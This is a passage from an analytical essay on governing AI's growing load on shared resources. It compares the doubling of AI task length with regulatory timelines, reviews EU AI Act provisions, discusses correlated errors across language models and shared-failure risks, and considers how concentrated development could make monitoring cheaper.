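One way to measure how fast AI is advancing is to track the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Other estimates of the doubling time range from about three months to a little over four. If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) in *m* months.

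The European Commission's enforcement powers began 24 months after the AI Act came into force, long enough for a 64-fold increase. New York's law takes effect about a year after its signing, long enough for an eightfold increase, and at least another year passes before the Illinois audits start. In July 2026 the EU also postponed its first group of duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027, which leaves time for a 16-fold increase. A two-week pause by every developer would delay growth of about 8 per cent.

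These figures have limits. METR, the research organisation behind the measure, considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and the best models reached that length in the spring of 2026. Lawmaking also includes useful work, such as hearing from the people a rule affects, and companies often start preparing before a law takes effect.

More importantly, longer tasks don't put proportionally more load on a shared resource, and for a commons, growth in load matters more than growth in ability. Between 2024 and May 2026, task length would have grown roughly 64-fold at this rate, while the number of security reports reaching curl grew four- or fivefold, doubling about once a year. Curl is only one project, though, and its reports rose suddenly rather than steadily.

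Decision-making centres close to a resource can sometimes keep up with AI. Curl's maintainers changed how they handled reports in January, March, July and October of 2026. No parliament could change its rules that often, and few people would want one to. Some rules also go out of date faster than others. A law that applies only to models above a certain size may miss smaller models that later become just as capable. A cap on strangers' open pull requests avoids this problem because it applies whatever the size of the model used.

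### Dangerous models and shared resources

Most of the measures in the table are meant to stop individual models from causing severe harm. A law that keeps a model from helping to make a weapon does not stop it from writing two hundred job applications. Such laws still help a commons in some ways, since an agent that breaks into computers also damages trust. The registers and audits they create could also serve other purposes later.

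The EU's rules come closest to protecting a shared resource. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting copyright, including machine-readable refusals by rights-holders, and must publish a summary of their training data. The AI Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. China has required labels on such content since September 2025. These rules are meant to protect information and trust, but labels have had mixed results in experiments, and publishing a summary of training data doesn't fund new writing.

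The AI Act might allow the Commission to go further, because its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole" that can spread widely. The slow loss of public information or trained professionals could arguably count. But the definition also ties the risk to what the most capable models can do, so an ordinary model that replaces trainees might not qualify.

None of the six measures limits the total load that AI agents place on websites, reviewers or recruiters, and none funds training for beginners. Websites, employers and professions still set most of the rules for those problems. An auditor could at least report how many requests a company's agents made and how many sites refused them, if the law or the accord required it.

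### Centres that fail together

The calculation with ten centres assumed that their mistakes were independent. Suppose instead that all ten use the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance of making them all fail at once, and that each centre's total risk, including this shared part, is still one in five. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1 per cent instead of one in ten million, nearly 100,000 times as high. Adding more centres that use the same model can't bring it below 1 per cent.

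AI models appear to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and others studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question has four possible answers, they would match by chance 33 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. So a city that uses one company's model and a hospital that uses another's may be less independent than they look.

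Organisations with separate managers and rules can still fail together if they depend on the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. The failure was obvious within minutes, which made it easier to fix. If many newspapers relied on models with the same blind spot, it might go unnoticed for years. There is no comparable record yet of many institutions failing together because of a shared language model.

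People can also avoid a rule by going elsewhere. Stern calls this leakage and notes that global corporations can move to another jurisdiction, resource or line of business. Maine's urchin buyers did this when they left an exhausted coast for another one. An AI user may not have to move. If one company's agent refuses to ignore a website's limits, the user can switch to another company's agent or download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run and alter.

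Whether AI developers will relocate to escape regulation is less clear. Large companies want European customers, and the EU's rules apply to models sold there wherever their makers are based. A company may instead follow strict European rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, a tendency the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". This is more likely with training, which a company does once for all its customers, than with a setting it can switch off outside Europe. Stern points out that institutions can also influence multinational companies by publicising good and bad practice, even without any power to punish them.

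### Few developers and cheaper monitoring

The concentration of AI development in a few companies makes shared failures likely, but it also makes oversight easier, because regulators can check six companies instead of hundreds of millions of users. If a developer makes its agents identify themselves and obey a website's limits by default, most of its customers will probably never change the setting. The ozone treaty worked partly because governments could control the production of ozone-depleting chemicals without inspecting every refrigerator.

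The study of Claude conversations measured some effects on users, but developers may not measure effects on other people or publish results that hurt their own interests. Evaluators who work inside the companies might solve this problem if they could choose what to measure and report their findings freely. This wouldn't cover open-weight models, because their developers can't see how people use them.

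AI could also make it easier for users to monitor one another. Earlier tools have changed what people can enforce. According to *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, private grazing land was expensive to protect until barbed wire made it cheap, and fishers can now report an unauthorised boat by radio or mobile phone. Ostrom and colleagues thought the internet would let large groups watch over resources that once only small groups could manage.

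Curl's AI reviewers and Korean Wikipedia's automatic labels are early signs of this, but in both cases people still had more work than they could handle. A cheap detector can find a thousand doubtful pages overnight, but someone then has to decide what to do with them.

There is less evidence on negotiation. AI delegates have helped groups of three to trade, but nobody has yet shown that AI can help thousands of strangers agree on a limit and keep to it. Agents could compare proposals from ten thousand websites in minutes and so remove much of the work of bargaining. But they would still be bargaining for their own users, and might hold back as the elected delegates did in the laboratory.
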